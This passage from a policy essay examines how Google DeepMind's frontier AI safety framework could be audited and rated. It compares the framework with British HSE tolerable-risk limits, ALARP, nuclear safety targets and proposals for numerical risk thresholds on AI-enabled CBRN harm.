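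This gives developers a reason to be vague. If Google DeepMind had kept version 1.0's robustness target and then released a model that missed it, the violation would be obvious. A company that replaces such a target with a judgment reduces its legal risk without making its models any safer. SB 53 limits this vagueness by listing topics that a framework must cover, but a developer can cover a topic without committing to a number.

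### Government review and outside auditors in the United States

The US government's review has no public standard. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), a Lawfare analysis, describes a June 2026 executive order that called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, which returned on July 1. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), from The Information, reports that the administration was still refusing in November to disclose information about the framework. The government can evidently stop a release, but outsiders can't tell what test result would lead officials to object.

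In September, Google and five other companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House, agreeing to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so Google may have to choose an auditor before it knows what the auditor will check.

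A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with accounting rules that the company did not write. An auditor of Google's AI safeguards could do something similar for some questions:

- **Procedure:** Did the governance function approve the release, and did it have the safety case when it did so? The Framework is specific enough to answer this.
- **Security:** Can one employee copy the weights, and would the defenses stop a group with €1 million to spend? RAND's benchmarks and the EU Code provide outside standards, though the auditor would still need to use judgment.
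- **Deployment risk:** Is the remaining chance of a CBRN attack acceptable? Neither the Framework nor the Code supplies a number.

For deployment risk, the auditor could check whether the evidence supports Google's estimate and whether the testers were skilled. But if Google estimated that a release would add a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe attack each year, the auditor could confirm the estimate and still have no basis for approving or rejecting the release. To address this, Google could write down a risk limit before testing and give it to the auditor. The auditor could then report whether Google had met the limit and whether it had changed it.

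### Outside ratings

Two nonprofits have graded Google DeepMind against outside standards. SaferAI scores companies on how they identify, analyze, evaluate and reduce risks, and on how they govern that process. In its July 2025 ratings, Google DeepMind received 20%, and Anthropic had the top score of 35%. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more of a company's conduct, including current harms and how much information the company shares. In the winter 2025 edition, Google DeepMind received a C, and Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+.

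Both ratings predate version 3.1, so they do not reflect its TCLs or higher recommended security. The Future of Life Institute's supporting material also compares companies' frameworks with the EU Code. *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) covers the Code's rules on release decisions and responsibilities, and *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) covers those on safeguards and security.

Ratings can show that a company's framework lacks something its competitors' frameworks have, and a low grade may embarrass the company into adding it. They are much less useful for judging whether a particular model's safeguards are strong enough, because the raters see little of the evidence. A company could probably improve its SaferAI score by publishing even a lax numerical limit on risk.

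### Industries that put numbers on safety

British regulators have published numbers for tolerable risk for decades. The inspector at the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, explain what level of risk it considered tolerable. HSE published its answer in 1988 and later extended the approach to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

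| Risk | HSE's guideline |
|---|---|
| A worker's yearly risk of death from the job | Generally intolerable above 1 in 1,000 |
| A member of the public's yearly risk of death from a hazard imposed on them | Generally intolerable above 1 in 10,000 |
| Either person's yearly risk | Broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million |
| A single accident that kills 50 or more people | Intolerable if more likely than 1 in 5,000 a year |

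Between the intolerable and broadly acceptable levels, a company must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The idea comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 court case about a miner's death.

In the earlier CBRN example, safeguards leave 0.9 expected deaths a year. Suppose another filter would halve that number, and society values preventing a death at £2 million. Preventing 0.45 deaths a year would then be worth £900,000, and an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify the filter only if it cost less than that per year. If regulators considered a cost grossly disproportionate only when it exceeded ten times the benefit, Google would have to install the filter at any cost up to £9 million a year. The factor of ten is illustrative, but ALARP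 requires some bias toward safety, and Google DeepMind's aim of "balancing safety with innovation" doesn't include one.

ALARP also differs in how far benefits can justify risk. A more useful plant can be allowed to create more risk, but normally not risk in the intolerable range. The operator writes the safety case, but a regulator can reject it.

These numbers are hard to apply to AI because the same risk can meet one limit and exceed another. The remaining 0.9 expected deaths come from a 9 in 100,000 yearly chance of a CBRN attack that kills 10,000 people. Spread over a population of 60 million, that is a yearly risk of about 1 in 67 million per person, well within the broadly acceptable range. The chance of an attack is also below HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 for accidents that kill at least 50 people. But it is nine times the nuclear regulator's stricter target in *Safety Assessment Principles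 for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), which is less than 1 in 100,000 a year at each site for accidents that kill 100 or more people.

Of these, the nuclear target is the best match for AI-enabled attacks, because it concerns rare accidents with many victims. A limit on individual risk would allow a company to endanger thousands of lives as long as the population was large enough. The nuclear target covers accidents that kill far fewer than 10,000 people, so the limit for AI-enabled attacks should arguably be lower.

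### Proposals for AI, and the problem of estimating

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider similar limits for AI. For example, a limit might forbid a model from raising the chance of a certain amount of cybercrime damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They think such limits are better founded than capability thresholds because the limits refer directly to the harm people want to avoid. They also think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set them.

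But they don't recommend that companies base release decisions mainly on these limits yet, because nobody can estimate the risks reliably enough. They suggest using a risk limit to set a capability threshold, and then relying mainly on that threshold. For Google DeepMind, this would mean choosing a maximum acceptable chance of a severe CBRN attack, working out which model capabilities would push the risk above it, and defining the CCL by those capabilities.

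Nuclear engineers have records of how often pumps and valves fail, which they can use to estimate the chance of several failing together. If each of three backup pumps fails 1 time in 100 and the failures are independent, all three will fail together 1 time in a million. Even this estimate can be badly wrong, since one flood could disable all three pumps. AI developers have no comparable records for biological attacks, and their estimates also have to account for attackers who deliberately look for the weakest safeguard.

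Still, a limit can be useful even when the estimates are poor. Suppose the limit is 1 in 100,000 a year, and experts' estimates for a model range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50,000. The experts disagree by a factor of 50, but every estimate is above the limit, so the model fails. If the estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million, some would be above the limit and others below it, and the company would need a rule for doubtful cases. It could require even the most pessimistic credible estimate to be below the limit, or use a safety margin like the one in the EU Code.

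Uncertainty also supports Google DeepMind's current approach less than it seems to. Reviewers who call a risk "acceptable" without giving a number rely on the same poor evidence as those who give one, so leaving out the number doesn't make their judgment more reliable.
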